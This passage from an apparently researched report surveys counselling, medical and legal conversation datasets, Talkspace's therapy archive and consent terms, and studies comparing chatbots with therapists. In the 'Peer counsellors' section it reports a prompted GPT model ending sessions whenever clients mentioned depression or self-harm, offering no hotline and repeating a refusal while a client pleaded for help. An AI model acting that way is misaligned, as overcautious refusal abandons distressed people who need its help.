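Researchers can bring back the preference for successful sessions when they filter the corpus. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) studied how a counselling session normally unfolds, but kept only 1,006 long, high-scoring sessions.

### Real counsellors with artificial clients

PsyDial is based on 2,382 real text sessions from a Chinese counselling platform. Qiu and Lan knew of no software that could reliably find every identifying detail in such conversations, so they replaced all the clients' messages. They used each client's messages to find a similar problem in PsyQA, then deleted the messages and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write new ones to fit that problem and the counsellor's replies. Two expert counsellors changed names and ages in the counsellors' messages, and a language model smoothed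 the wording. Experts compared 500 of the new dialogues with the originals and found no private information carried over.

The resulting dataset preserves a working counsellor's decisions about when to ask and when to hold back, which no corpus of acted conversations does, but it loses what the counsellor was responding to. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* that GPT-4o could see the counsellor's later messages while writing the client's earlier ones. If the counsellor's next message was about loneliness, the model could have the client make a lonely remark just before it. Some of the counsellor's apparent responsiveness therefore comes from how the client's messages were written. The smoothing also lengthened the counsellors' messages from 24 characters to 31.

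Researchers can also pay for transcripts. Wu and colleagues mention Alexander Street, a publisher that sells collections of therapy transcripts to libraries. A subscription lets a student read the transcripts but does not by itself let anyone publish a training corpus made from them.

### Medicine

Medicine has far more open data, but little of it is conversation. MIMIC, the best-known collection, holds de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and researchers can use it after completing a course and signing an agreement. Its latest version includes 331,794 discharge summaries, which hospital staff write when a patient leaves. A summary might record that the patient denies chest pain, but it won't show how the doctor asked or that the patient first said it was only indigestion.

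To study the conversations themselves, researchers mostly rely on acted ones. PriMock57 contains 57 mock appointments between doctors and actors, with audio, transcripts and the doctors' notes. In another collection, doctors and medical students acted out 272 interviews, mostly about breathing problems. These collections are useful for testing software that writes notes, but because the patients aren't really ill, they are less useful for teaching a model to deal with a frightened patient.

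MedDialog contains about 3.4 million real exchanges between patients and doctors in Chinese and about 260,000 in English, all gathered from consultation websites. The English exchanges average about two messages, one from the patient and one from the doctor, so they have the same limits as forum data.

### Law

Legal text is plentiful because courts and legislatures publish it. The Pile of Law, a 2022 collection of about 256 gigabytes, includes judgments, statutes, contracts and posts from Reddit's legal advice forum. No comparable corpus of real consultations between lawyers and clients appears to exist, probably because a client who donates a record of a consultation may forfeit privilege over it.

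If the fire chief in the earlier example sued his town and the case went to judgment, the opinion would probably give the dates of his dismissal and his complaint, but it would not show that his lawyer had to ask for them, or which other questions turned up nothing useful. Most people with a legal problem never reach a judgment, and a client whose lawyer talks him out of a hopeless claim leaves no public record.

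Public trial transcripts and depositions filed in court show lawyers asking questions, but usually to commit witnesses to definite answers. A model that learned to interview from those records could alarm a client by questioning them the same way.

### The inventory

| Corpus | Size | Who is speaking | How it was made | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit support forums (Saha and colleagues' sample) | 24,114 posts, 138,758 replies | Strangers | Users posted it | Professional treatment |
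| PsyQA | About 22,000 questions, 56,000 answers | Users of a Chinese support platform | Researchers collected public posts | Any second turn |
| ESConv | 1,300 chats | Crowdworkers on both sides | Paid chats, filtered for quality and improvement | Professionals; challenging a belief |
| AnnoMI | 133 conversations | Demonstrators | Transcripts of training videos | Unplanned failures |
| HOPE | 212 sessions, only partly released | People in YouTube counselling videos | Corrected machine transcripts | Which clients are real |
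| KokoroChat | 6,589 sessions | Counsellors in both roles | Typed role-play | Actual clients; voices |
| PsyDial | 2,382 sessions | Real counsellors, artificial clients | Rebuilt from a private archive | What the clients wrote |
| Alexander Street | Depends on the subscription | Therapists and clients | A publisher sells access | Permission to republish |
| MIMIC | 331,794 discharge summaries, plus other records | Hospital staff | De-identified hospital records | The conversation |
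| PriMock57 | 57 appointments | Doctors and actors | Mock consultations | Illness |
| MedDialog | About 3.7 million exchanges | Patients and doctors | Collected from consultation websites | Physical examination; most follow-up questions |
| Pile of Law | About 256 gigabytes | Judges, legislators, forum users | Public records and posts | Lawyers advising their clients |

### What the filters favour

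Public posts tend to be about crises or requests for advice. Staged sessions usually show a single meeting about a single problem, with a therapist who does well or fails instructively. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the true value of therapeutic support lies in continuity, trust and an understanding built over time. None of the open counselling corpora in the table is designed to follow one client from session to session. The public data therefore lacks later sessions, such as a thirtieth appointment, when therapist and client have a shared history and perhaps an old disagreement.

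Small talk is also mostly missing. People leave it out of forum posts and hospital notes, and demonstrators with eight minutes get straight to the point. Gong and colleagues note that it is common in ESConv, but the supporters there are peers, and professional norms discourage much of their chattiness. The public data therefore contains little evidence of how a therapist chats with a nervous client before the hard part of a session.

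Most public data that records outcomes doesn't include the conversations that came before them. Hospital records can show whether a patient died or came back, and a court judgment shows who won. The counselling corpora include the conversations but don't record how clients fared later. ESConv's distress ratings come from the end of the chat, and KokoroChat's scores come from a colleague playing the client.

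A developer can partly correct for a rare kind of conversation by using it more often in training, for example by counting each of AnnoMI's 23 bad sessions five times. This doesn't help when a kind of conversation is absent from the data, and neither does collecting more of the same public data.

### Languages and countries

The available data depends heavily on the language. English has Reddit, American hospital records and many video demonstrations. Chinese has PsyQA, PsyDial and most of MedDialog, because people in China use online platforms where doctors and counsellors answer in writing. Japanese has by far the most hours of performed counselling in the table. Legal data also varies by country. American courts normally publish judgments with the parties' names, while German courts remove the names and publish only a small share of their decisions.

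*Multilingual KokoroChat* translates Japanese counselling sessions into English and Chinese. Its translation prompt calls for polite, natural expressions that suit counselling, so a curt client may sound more polite in translation. The translated sessions also keep Japanese assumptions about what people tell a counsellor about their family. For most other languages, developers will probably depend on translation or model-generated text.

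### The human reference

To test whether a chatbot or a simulated client behaves realistically, researchers usually compare it with a "human" corpus, often one from the table because they have no alternative. Later papers tend to describe the data as more authentic than earlier ones did. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes ESConv's paid chats as "real-world" dialogues. *AROMA* (2026), a study of the roles that AI plays in emotional support, says AnnoMI has "real clients", although Wu and colleagues call its conversations demonstrations. Qi and Inaba classify PsyDial as human data, *AROMA* classifies it as human–AI data, and Gong and colleagues call it "semi-real".

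Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, checked their simulated chats against HOPE, which they describe as real counselling transcripts. The simulated clients revealed 9.03 of 21 personal attributes on average, close to the 9.11 revealed by HOPE's clients. But HOPE's transcripts come from YouTube videos, so the match may not hold for private counselling. A client in a demonstration may mention her age and job early on so that viewers can follow, and nobody knows whether clients in private do the same.

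The references also differ in how often the human helpers ask questions. Malhotra and colleagues' counts imply that about 65% of therapist utterances in HOPE are questions or requests. In ESConv, the figure is 21%, based on the supporters' own labels. The two labelling schemes differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A chatbot that asked a question in 40% of its turns would ask fewer than the therapists in HOPE but more than the supporters in ESConv, so the complaint that newer models ask too many questions depends partly on which humans they are compared with.

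Endings vary just as much. Gong and colleagues used one model to label emotions in every corpus they studied, and found that 67.3% of ESConv's conversations end on a positive note, compared with 27.7% of AnnoMI's. Part of the gap reflects the subject, since many people in AnnoMI have come to discuss their smoking and aren't especially upset. Part may also come from ESConv's approval check, if the larger public release went through a similar one. In that case, a simulator tuned to match ESConv would learn the effects of Liu and colleagues' quality control as well as how people recover.

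Gong and colleagues class only one of their ten datasets, ESConv, as real. They call it a conservative public anchor because its supporters are neither professionals nor crisis counsellors. Supporters in ESConv talk about themselves in 11.9% of their turns, compared with 1.2% for the counsellors in AnnoMI and PsyDial. A simulated therapist who never talks about themselves is therefore quite close to professional practice, though unlike the supporters in ESConv.

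Some proposed tests use no human conversations as a reference. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) recommend drawing test conversations for trauma therapy from a synthetic dataset of 500 cases. Related work by the same group used 308 real therapy sessions. Such sessions were not performed for an audience, so they could show which public reference is closest to ordinary practice, but they are held in private archives.

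## Private archives of real sessions, and who consented

Companies that sell therapy online hold records of far more sessions than any university, and at least one has trained a chatbot on its clients' records. A company that runs its own platform already has the conversations on its servers, while a research team may have to transcribe YouTube videos because clinics won't release their sessions. Privacy rules therefore allow only a few models to be trained on real sessions.

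### Talkspace's archive

Talkspace, an American company, has offered therapy by text, audio and video since 2012. Clients can write to their therapist at any hour and get an answer later. Much of the treatment is therefore already in writing and needs no transcription. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its 6,000 therapists conducted 933,000 sessions in the first half of 2026 with clients who had insurance or an employer's plan. At that rate, Talkspace conducts more sessions in two days than there are in all of KokoroChat, the large Japanese corpus of role-played counselling.

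At an investors' conference, Talkspace (2025) said it had stored 8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments, 4.3 million "psych notes", 1.2 million diagnoses and 450,000 treatment plans, among other items. Its archive has about 2,000 times as many words as the archive of real sessions used in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics*.

Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* calls the 140 million items "message exchanges", but the company called them "messages", so a question and its answer would count as two messages. If nearly all the words come from messages, the average message is about 57 words long, which is closer to the length of a short letter than to a line of live conversation.

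The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that Talkspace built its chatbot, Tee, on some 450 million "therapy-related pieces of data", including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. Excluding words, the 2025 list totals about 160 million items. The archive took twelve years to build and is unlikely to have nearly tripled in the next year and a half, so the larger figure probably counts smaller pieces, such as separate entries in one record. Neither figure measures how many exchanges between a therapist and a client Tee learned from.

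Even so, the archive probably contains much of what the public data lacks. Clients stay for months, so it should include later sessions as well as first ones. It also holds millions of assessments, which Talkspace could match to the conversations before them and use to reward a model when clients recover. It is less useful for teaching timing, such as when to let a silence continue, because a therapist replying by text may not answer until the next morning.

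### Tee and the sale to Universal Health Services

Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs* reported in August 2025 that Talkspace planned to build its own language models from de-identified records of twelve years of therapy. By the following February, according to Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), the company had a model "trained and fine-tuned" on its mental health data and was testing it with users.

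Talkspace launched Tee on 9 June (Talkspace, 2026). It is open to adults and costs $19.99 a month after a free week. It remembers earlier conversations, screens for ten kinds of risk, including suicide and violence, and brings in a licensed clinician when needed. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Tee is not a clinician and does not diagnose.

The launch statement describes Tee as a "fine-tuned" model, which suggests that Talkspace trained an existing general model further. The most useful test would compare Tee with that starting model, or with a version trained on everything except the sessions. The launch statement includes neither comparison, so Tee shows that a company can train on therapy records, but not yet how much they improve the model.

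Universal Health Services (UHS), one of the largest American operators of psychiatric hospitals, bought Talkspace for $835 million. The sale closed on Monday 17 August (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘Ultimately it’s going to be a great financial decision’*). HIPAA bans selling records without authorisation but makes an exception for the sale of a whole healthcare business, so clients who had shared messages on Talkspace did not have to agree again when the owner changed.

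If Talkspace licensed its models, other organisations, such as hospitals, could also use what the models learned from sessions without seeing any client's messages. When an analyst asked about licensing the models to other organisations, Cohen answered "any and all of the above, depending on what happens", according to Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025).

### What Talkspace's clients agreed to

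The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says Tee's data came from users who "had consented to share" it. The consent was probably very general. Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) says the company may de-identify clients' health information and use it for any purpose, including developing AI tools, without further consent. Clients agree to this when they accept the service, unless they have a different agreement with the company.

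The notice took effect in March 2025, two months after Talkspace counted its 140 million messages. Under the notice, changes also apply to all the information the company already has. Someone who stopped therapy in 2018 may therefore have contributed to Tee under terms they never read. This can be legal, but "consented to share" suggests a choice that many clients probably didn't know they were making.

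Therapists also have a part in the decision. Most Talkspace clients see independent therapists, whose contracts with the company must allow the de-identification.

In 2022, three US senators asked Talkspace how it handled patient data. Its chief legal officer replied that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes", according to Proof News. It's a stretch to call training a paid chatbot a therapeutic purpose, particularly when the company says the chatbot isn't therapy.

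Large customers can get better terms than individuals. New York City pays for teenagers to use Talkspace, and a spokesperson for its health department told Proof News that the company may use the teenagers' data only to provide the service. Under Talkspace's policy, European users can opt out of some processing, while American users can ask the company to delete their data but don't get the same opt-out.

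Conversations with Tee can become training data in turn. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force when Tee launched, let the company use transcripts to develop new products. Its *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), from November, lists Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of supporting functions and says their contracts forbid them from training on users' information.

### The Kamrass case

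A complete written record of therapy is useful to people other than AI developers. AdventHealth dismissed Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit, and wrote to her therapist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. She also brought a pregnancy discrimination claim, and her therapist agreed to testify for her.

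AdventHealth's lawyers then obtained a court order for Kamrass's Talkspace records. According to Proof News, her former employer produced a transcript of every word she had typed to her therapist. The therapist said she was shocked by how much information AdventHealth had. A federal judge eventually ruled for AdventHealth, which argued that it had dismissed Kamrass because it was closing a facility.

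A plaintiff gives up privilege over her therapy by putting her own mental condition in dispute, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Denying Defendants’ Joint Motion to Compel* explains in an unrelated case. Calling the therapist as a witness probably had that effect here.

The case did not involve AI training, and an employer can also demand the records of a therapist who works on paper. But Linda Michaels, a psychologist who has campaigned against Talkspace's practices, notes in Proof News that such a therapist might have only a few sentences about each session. De-identifying a training copy would not have helped Kamrass, because the employer wanted the original with her name on it. Deleting the messages would have protected her best, but it would also have made them unavailable for training.

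### Slingshot and Lyra

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, launched a chatbot called Ash in July 2025. According to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025), partner organisations provided therapy data in "dozens of therapeutic styles and approaches", and Slingshot's clinicians wrote further responses for Ash to learn from. The article does not name the partners, so it gives readers no way to check what the partners' clients agreed to.

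Tech Brew puts this dataset at about 1% of the size of the base model's training data. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, by Slingshot's computing provider Nebius, mentions Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, as one of the models Slingshot trained. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. One percent of that is 360 billion tokens, or 45 million sessions at roughly 8,000 tokens each. Talkspace would need more than 20 years to hold that many sessions at its 2026 pace. Either the percentage refers to a much smaller base model, or most of the dataset is other material, such as notes, manuals or generated text.

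Ash also learns from its users. In the last stage of training, a scoring model rewards good replies, and Nebius says clinicians' judgments count most in the score. The rest of the score comes from another language model and from users' behaviour, including their ratings and whether they return to the app. Returning is an ambiguous signal, because someone who feels better may have no reason to come back.

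In slides prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app". Frederic Reamer, an expert on ethics in social work, told ClearHealthCosts that he thinks platforms like Ash are outside HIPAA, as most wellness apps are. ClearHealthCosts also describes a study of about 300 users whose anxiety and depression improved, but the study had no control group, so it cannot show that Ash caused the improvement, let alone that the therapy data did.

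Lyra Health, which provides therapy and coaching through employers, is harder to classify. Its *HIPAA Notice of Privacy Practices for Lyra Clinical Associates P.C* (2025) says that the company may record clients' interactions with providers, and that clients can decline. It also says the company may keep de-identified information for the "training, and development of our services". "Training" could mean teaching a model or teaching staff.

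Lyra Health's *The Polaris Principles* (2025) says that the company trains its AI on data "linked to proven clinical outcomes". This could mean sessions matched with clients' later symptoms, which would be the scarcest kind of material, or it could mean exercises and treatment manuals that did well in trials. The chatbot, which Lyra announced in *Introducing Lyra AI* (2025), began as a pilot for clients in coaching.

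WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes a less formal market, in which an anonymous website offered people $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio from their own therapy. Jessica Jackson, who chairs the American Psychological Association's committee on mental health technology, said that clients were recording sessions without telling their therapists. She and her colleagues assumed that the buyer was training a language model but never learned who it was.

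### Companies that rule out training

Many of the companies that now record therapy say they don't train on it. Berries, for example, records sessions for therapists and drafts their clinical notes. Its co-chief executive told NPR in *Therapists are using AI to take notes* that the company deletes the audio immediately and does not train its models on what people say in therapy. The health system Kaiser Permanente, whose clinicians use a similar tool called Abridge, says that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and that the data is not used to train AI models, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*.

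Grow Therapy, which runs a platform for therapists, makes a narrower promise. It uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to summarise sessions, and its contracts forbid outside suppliers from keeping the data or training on it. But Grow's own staff and systems can use session data for "service improvement" during the 30 days before the company deletes transcripts. Its promise about training covers only "external, third-party AI models", which leaves room for Grow to train its own model.

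Talkspace has used the same arrangement for its note-writing tools, which ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Talkspace tells clients that neither company can use the data to improve its products. A session can therefore help train Talkspace's model but not the OpenAI model that summarised it.

These are companies' descriptions of themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them. Patients seldom see the contracts between health systems and AI vendors. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup that these contracts vary widely on training, de-identification and what happens to the data afterwards.

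### Which chats the AI companies train on

Developers of general chatbots treat personal accounts very differently from professional ones. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic began doing so only in autumn 2025, for free and paid personal accounts, unless the user switched this off. It also extended its storage of the chats it could train on from 30 days to five years.

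OpenAI has a similar switch for ChatGPT, with an exception that is easy to miss. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on that conversation. For example, a user who gives a thumbs down to a callous reply about their divorce may let OpenAI train on the whole discussion.

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, as a separate space where people can connect their medical records, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. If people describe their symptoms in an ordinary chat instead, the usual setting applies. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude business customers' data from training by default, including data from apps that use their models through an API.

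| Where someone describes their panic attacks | May the general AI developer train on it? | May the platform or clinic train its own model on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A personal ChatGPT or Claude account | Yes, unless the user opts out | The developer is the platform |
| ChatGPT Health | Not for OpenAI's foundation models | The developer is the platform |
| Ash | Slingshot trains its own version of an open model | Yes |
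| Tee | No | Yes, under the policy at launch |
| A Talkspace session | No | Yes, after de-identification |
| A Grow Therapy session | No | Its published answers leave this open |
| A session recorded with Berries | Berries says it does not train on sessions | Berries does not offer this |

The more clinical the setting, the less a general model can learn from its own use there. This matters most for corrections, such as a therapist's edits to an AI-drafted note, which show what the model got wrong and what a professional would have written instead. Developers would normally pay for such examples. Clinics produce them every day in their ordinary work, but developers' contracts usually prevent their use.

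Consumer chats provide plenty of feedback, but it comes from the people seeking help. They can say that a reply felt cold but may not notice that it missed a sign of mania.

These limits come largely from contracts, so they could change if a clinic agreed to let a developer train on de-identified sessions. Clinics have reason to refuse, since patients might object and the clinic would get much of the blame for a leak. Promising never to train on patients' data also helps developers sell to hospitals, which gives them a reason not to press for access.

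### Who agrees to share

If developers relied on individual permission instead, the people who gave it would differ from those who refused. The best evidence comes from medical records. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for access to their records. About two-thirds of the patients agreed. They differed from those who refused in characteristics such as age, sex, income and health, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies.

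Because of this inconsistency, developers have no standard way to correct for who refuses. If older men consistently refused more often, for example, developers could give more weight to those who agreed. In therapy, people may also refuse because of what they discuss in the session.

Suppose that a share *p* of all sessions concern something that a client fears others will find out, such as an affair or a crime. Clients agree to share a fraction *a* of those sessions and a fraction *b* of the rest. The sensitive sessions then make up this share of the corpus:

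*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If, for illustration, 10% of therapy sessions were sensitive, and clients consented to share 30% of those and 70% of the rest, sensitive sessions would make up only about 4.5% of the corpus. Giving them extra weight in training could restore their share to 10%, but the clients with the most to hide might still be missing altogether.

Talkspace makes its data terms part of the service, so clients can't refuse them on a separate form. Its archive is still selective. It covers clients who have suitable insurance, are comfortable typing to a stranger and were willing to join, and therapists who chose to work for a platform.

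How clients are asked can also affect whether they consent. Kaiser clinicians told The Markup that patients often hear how the recording tool reduces doctors' paperwork and gives doctors more time with their families, so a patient may feel guilty about saying no. When one of the clinicians, Ligia Pacheco, was a patient herself, her doctor told her he would use the tool instead of asking for her permission. She refused, noticed that he seemed uncomfortable afterwards, and later found another doctor.

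General surveys suggest that many people are wary. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited by NPR, about 77% of Americans worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. In a YouGov survey, about 11% were open to using AI for mental health care. Neither question was about recording therapy sessions. *Patient Comfort With Audio or Video Recording of Their Psychotherapy Sessions* (Briggie, Hilsenroth and colleagues, 2016) found that most patients at a university clinic would at least consider being recorded. But patients at a training clinic may expect recordings, and letting a supervisor listen is a much smaller step than letting a company train a commercial chatbot on the session.

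### Whether recording changes the session

Some therapists think no consent procedure could solve the problem. In *Why AI Can't Replicate Psychotherapy*, the psychologist Jonathan Shedler argues that patients reveal themselves only when privacy is absolute. He says expert therapists know this and would never let a company record their sessions, even with the patient's consent, and that only poorly trained therapists would agree. Even if an expert did agree, he argues, the recording would change the relationship, so the model would still not learn from real therapy.

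Shedler's claim about experts is too strong. Carl Rogers, one of the most influential therapists of the twentieth century, recorded his sessions, published a complete transcript of one treatment in 1942, and was one of the three therapists who treated Gloria on film. Clinical trials of psychotherapy routinely record sessions to check that therapists follow the method, and some of those therapists are very good. Being asked to sell sessions to an AI company is different from being asked to take part in a trial, though, and Shedler may still be right about the average therapist who would sell them.

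His claim that recording changes therapy has more support among clinicians. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, told NPR that clients' awareness of something else listening can "subtly alter their disclosure". Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist, told The Markup that recording changes the patient's demeanour. Both are describing their beliefs, and neither can compare the same session with and without the recorder.

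NPR also reports that Molly Quinn, a librarian, had asked for time to research her therapist's AI note-taker before agreeing to it. Halfway through the session, she realised it was already recording. She froze, then kept talking. Afterwards she felt violated, and she eventually changed therapists. Her case shows how much harm recording can do when a client hasn't agreed to it, but it is weaker evidence about clients who have.

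Kamrass wrote candidly to her Talkspace therapist even though the app was storing every word. She probably thought of the messages as a conversation, not as a record that a court could order the company to hand over. The most candid archives may therefore come from clients who thought least about where their words would go. If companies explained the risks properly, some clients would refuse and others would presumably write more carefully. Better consent could make the data less revealing, which gives any company that profits from the archive a reason not to explain the risks fully.

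The argument for sharing therapy sessions is that many people cannot afford a therapist or face a long wait, and already take their problems to chatbots trained on little real therapy. If recorded sessions made those chatbots safer, some clients might be glad to contribute, as patients donate tissue for research. Jackson told WHYY that she had recorded sessions as a student so her supervisor could comment on them. Clients had agreed to specific conditions, and only therapists in training could hear the anonymised audio. She objects to the $50 website mainly because it gave none of these details.

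Supporters can also cite benefits from software that reads sessions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that a Talkspace model flagged around 32,000 clients whose messages suggested a risk of self-harm, and that more than half of those still in care improved. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have improved anyway. Sentio, which trains therapists, argues that the emotional tone of transcripts could supplement questionnaires about distress. It analyses videos from its own clinic with open-source tools, an approach that lets a clinic get this kind of benefit without giving its sessions to an AI company.

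It is hard to test whether recording makes clients less candid, because researchers cannot examine unrecorded sessions. They could instead ask clients afterwards, anonymously, what they had held back. Blanchard and Farber (2016) surveyed 547 clients this way for *Lying in Psychotherapy*, and 93% remembered lying to their therapist at some point, so even ordinary private therapy isn't fully candid.

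A good experiment would recruit clients willing to accept any of three arrangements and randomly assign each client to one: no recording, a recording for the therapist's supervisor, or a recording that an AI company could train on. If the AI group held back more than the supervisor group, the intended use would be the problem, and stricter limits on who receives the recordings might help. If both recorded groups held back more than the unrecorded group, Shedler would be right that the recorder itself changes the session. The experiment would still miss everyone who refused to take part.

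## Tests of how models differ from trained professionals

Researchers can see how a model differs from a therapist by having both reply to the same client. They usually write the client's messages in advance or copy them from an old session, which makes the replies comparable. But asking a good question brings out nothing new from the client, because the client's next message is already fixed.

### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

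In addition to the messages about the girlfriend and the family, Scholich and colleagues wrote a scenario in which a client describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. The 17 therapists spent about 20 minutes typing their own answers to both scenarios. They then read six logs from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two raters labelled the replies using a standard inventory of what therapists do.

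| Average count | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots made more suggestions than the therapists partly because they wrote 3.6 times as much. Per 1,000 words, they made fewer, about 5 to the therapists' 8. They also asked for details less often, and adjusting for length widens that gap, to about 2 requests per 1,000 words against the therapists' 17.

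The therapists also noticed that the chatbots didn't check how users reacted to their advice. One therapist would have offered a few options and asked what the client thought of them. Another said Replika's advice sounded like that of a trainee, who wants to help and so tells clients what to do.

The chatbots had readily given instructions about the relationship, but they became tentative when the client became suicidal. Pi, for example, wrote "please don't do that". The therapists, who had held back advice until then, said they would now be blunt, asking about a plan, the means and any earlier attempts, and insisting that the client get help immediately. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number, and two of those, Claude and the Character.ai chatbot, did so two messages after the client had mentioned suicide.

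Both sides answered in writing, so the text format cannot explain these differences. The sample is small, though, and the chatbots date from May 2024.

### Peer counsellors and a prompted model

An early attempt to fix such faults with a prompt had mixed results. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) followed seven volunteers at an online support platform that gives lay people 25 to 40 hours of training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The volunteers spent more than a year writing a prompt to make OpenAI's GPT models follow the manual used in that training, and tested it in 109 sessions with themselves as the clients.

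The researchers then took 27 text sessions between volunteers and real clients, who had agreed to publication, and replayed them with the prompted model. After each of the model's questions, they pasted in whichever of the client's original messages answered it. Three clinical psychologists rated all 54 sessions from 0 to 6 on a standard scale of CBT competence, without being told which ones used the model.

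The volunteers scored higher on collaboration (4.1 against 2.9) and on guided discovery (3.9 against 2.5), which means leading clients to their own conclusions. The model scored higher on setting an agenda (3.2 against 2.4). In one session, a volunteer asked a client about the history of his panic attacks and worked out that he had recently become a father and felt new cultural expectations. The model also identified that he had a child but did not ask about it.

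The replay method both helped and hurt the model on these scores. The client's messages contained details that the volunteer's questions had drawn out, which helped the model. But the client had been talking to the volunteer, so the model could not build its own collaboration with the client.

If a client mentioned depression or self-harm, the model ended the session without offering a hotline, and in one case repeated the same refusal while the client pleaded for help. The volunteers instead continued when problems were beyond their ability to handle. One treated self-harm as a common response to stress.

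### Questions, exercises and repairs in 2026

The 2026 models no longer ask too few questions. Baldo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two settings. In one, a model read a real session up to some point and wrote the clinician's next turn. In the other, it ran a whole session with a second model playing the client. An automatic classifier then sorted the turns into the ten moves.

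In the real sessions, the models often kept probing a topic after the client had said enough, while the clinicians moved on to something practical. But when GPT led the session, it asked roughly half as many questions and reflected the client's words back three times as often. The models' tendency to ask too many questions therefore depends a good deal on the setting.

When the models led a session themselves, they almost never started an exercise such as slow breathing, but they continued one at a normal rate if a clinician had already started it. They can evidently conduct these exercises, so their failure to teach skills comes from not starting them.

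Baldo and colleagues then gave the models the ten moves as tools, which are functions a model calls before it replies, so that it had to choose a move first. Without further training, this roughly halved the average difference from the clinicians and cut GPT's to about a quarter. Putting the same list in the prompt had little effect. With the tools, at least one of four attempts matched the clinician's move 63% of the time, up from 55%. Skill-building still made up at most 2% of moves in the sessions that models led.

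Models also have trouble repairing ruptures, the term therapists use for strains in their relationship with a client. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations based on a manual that defines 14 signs of rupture, such as denial or complaints about progress. They gave seven of the conversations to each of 22 clinicians and trainees, and all 21 to ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

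The models named the intended sign in 90% to 100% of cases and the experts in only 56%. This gap is weaker evidence of the models' skill than it looks, because the researchers had written each conversation to illustrate an entry in the manual, and the experts who knew the manual agreed with it more often. In one conversation, all seven experts chose the same "wrong" answer, which casts doubt on the official one. One expert declined to treat short replies as a rupture without knowing how the client usually talks.

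The experts rated the models' repairs at about 3 out of 5 and thought the models moved to problem-solving too early. Gemini proposed changing the task or goal in 11 of its 21 repairs. The experts more often explored what had happened, and used all ten of the manual's repair strategies. But the instructions limited each model to a single strategy, while the experts could combine several. Nobody rated the experts' own repairs, which might also have received disappointing scores.

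### Where models match or beat professionals

Motivational interviewing is the clearest success for models in therapy. For *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues recorded 34 sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and 30 consenting patients in Bengaluru. Three models then wrote their own version of each of the psychiatrist's turns. Two trained coders scored every version without being told who had written it, and a ranking combined the scores with a penalty for long replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

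The coders classed 96% of the models' reflections as complex, meaning that they added to what the patient had said, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The models made at least 2.8 reflections for every question they asked, and the psychiatrist made 1.2.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The psychiatrist was talking to a patient in real time and used a median of 7 words per turn, while the models wrote 27 to 46 words using a prompt that the researchers had refined for this method. The models' replies also had no effect on the rest of the conversation, because the next turn always came from the real session. In a separate set of 96 scripted conversations, a psychiatrist had time to polish the human replies, and the best models beat her only some of the time. She was also one of the two coders, so she may have recognised her own writing.

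Models also do well when the task is to write a single answer, as in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*. Most of the weaknesses that the other studies found in models involve deciding what to do next in a conversation.

One model has outperformed doctors in something close to a full consultation. Tu and colleagues at Google (2025) had actors playing patients chat by text with either AMIE, a research model, or one of 20 primary care doctors, across 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE's advantage seems to come more from interpreting patients' answers than from asking questions, since it diagnosed about as well from the doctors' conversations as from its own. Its training data included nearly 100,000 transcripts of real medical visits, but the study didn't test a version trained without them, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

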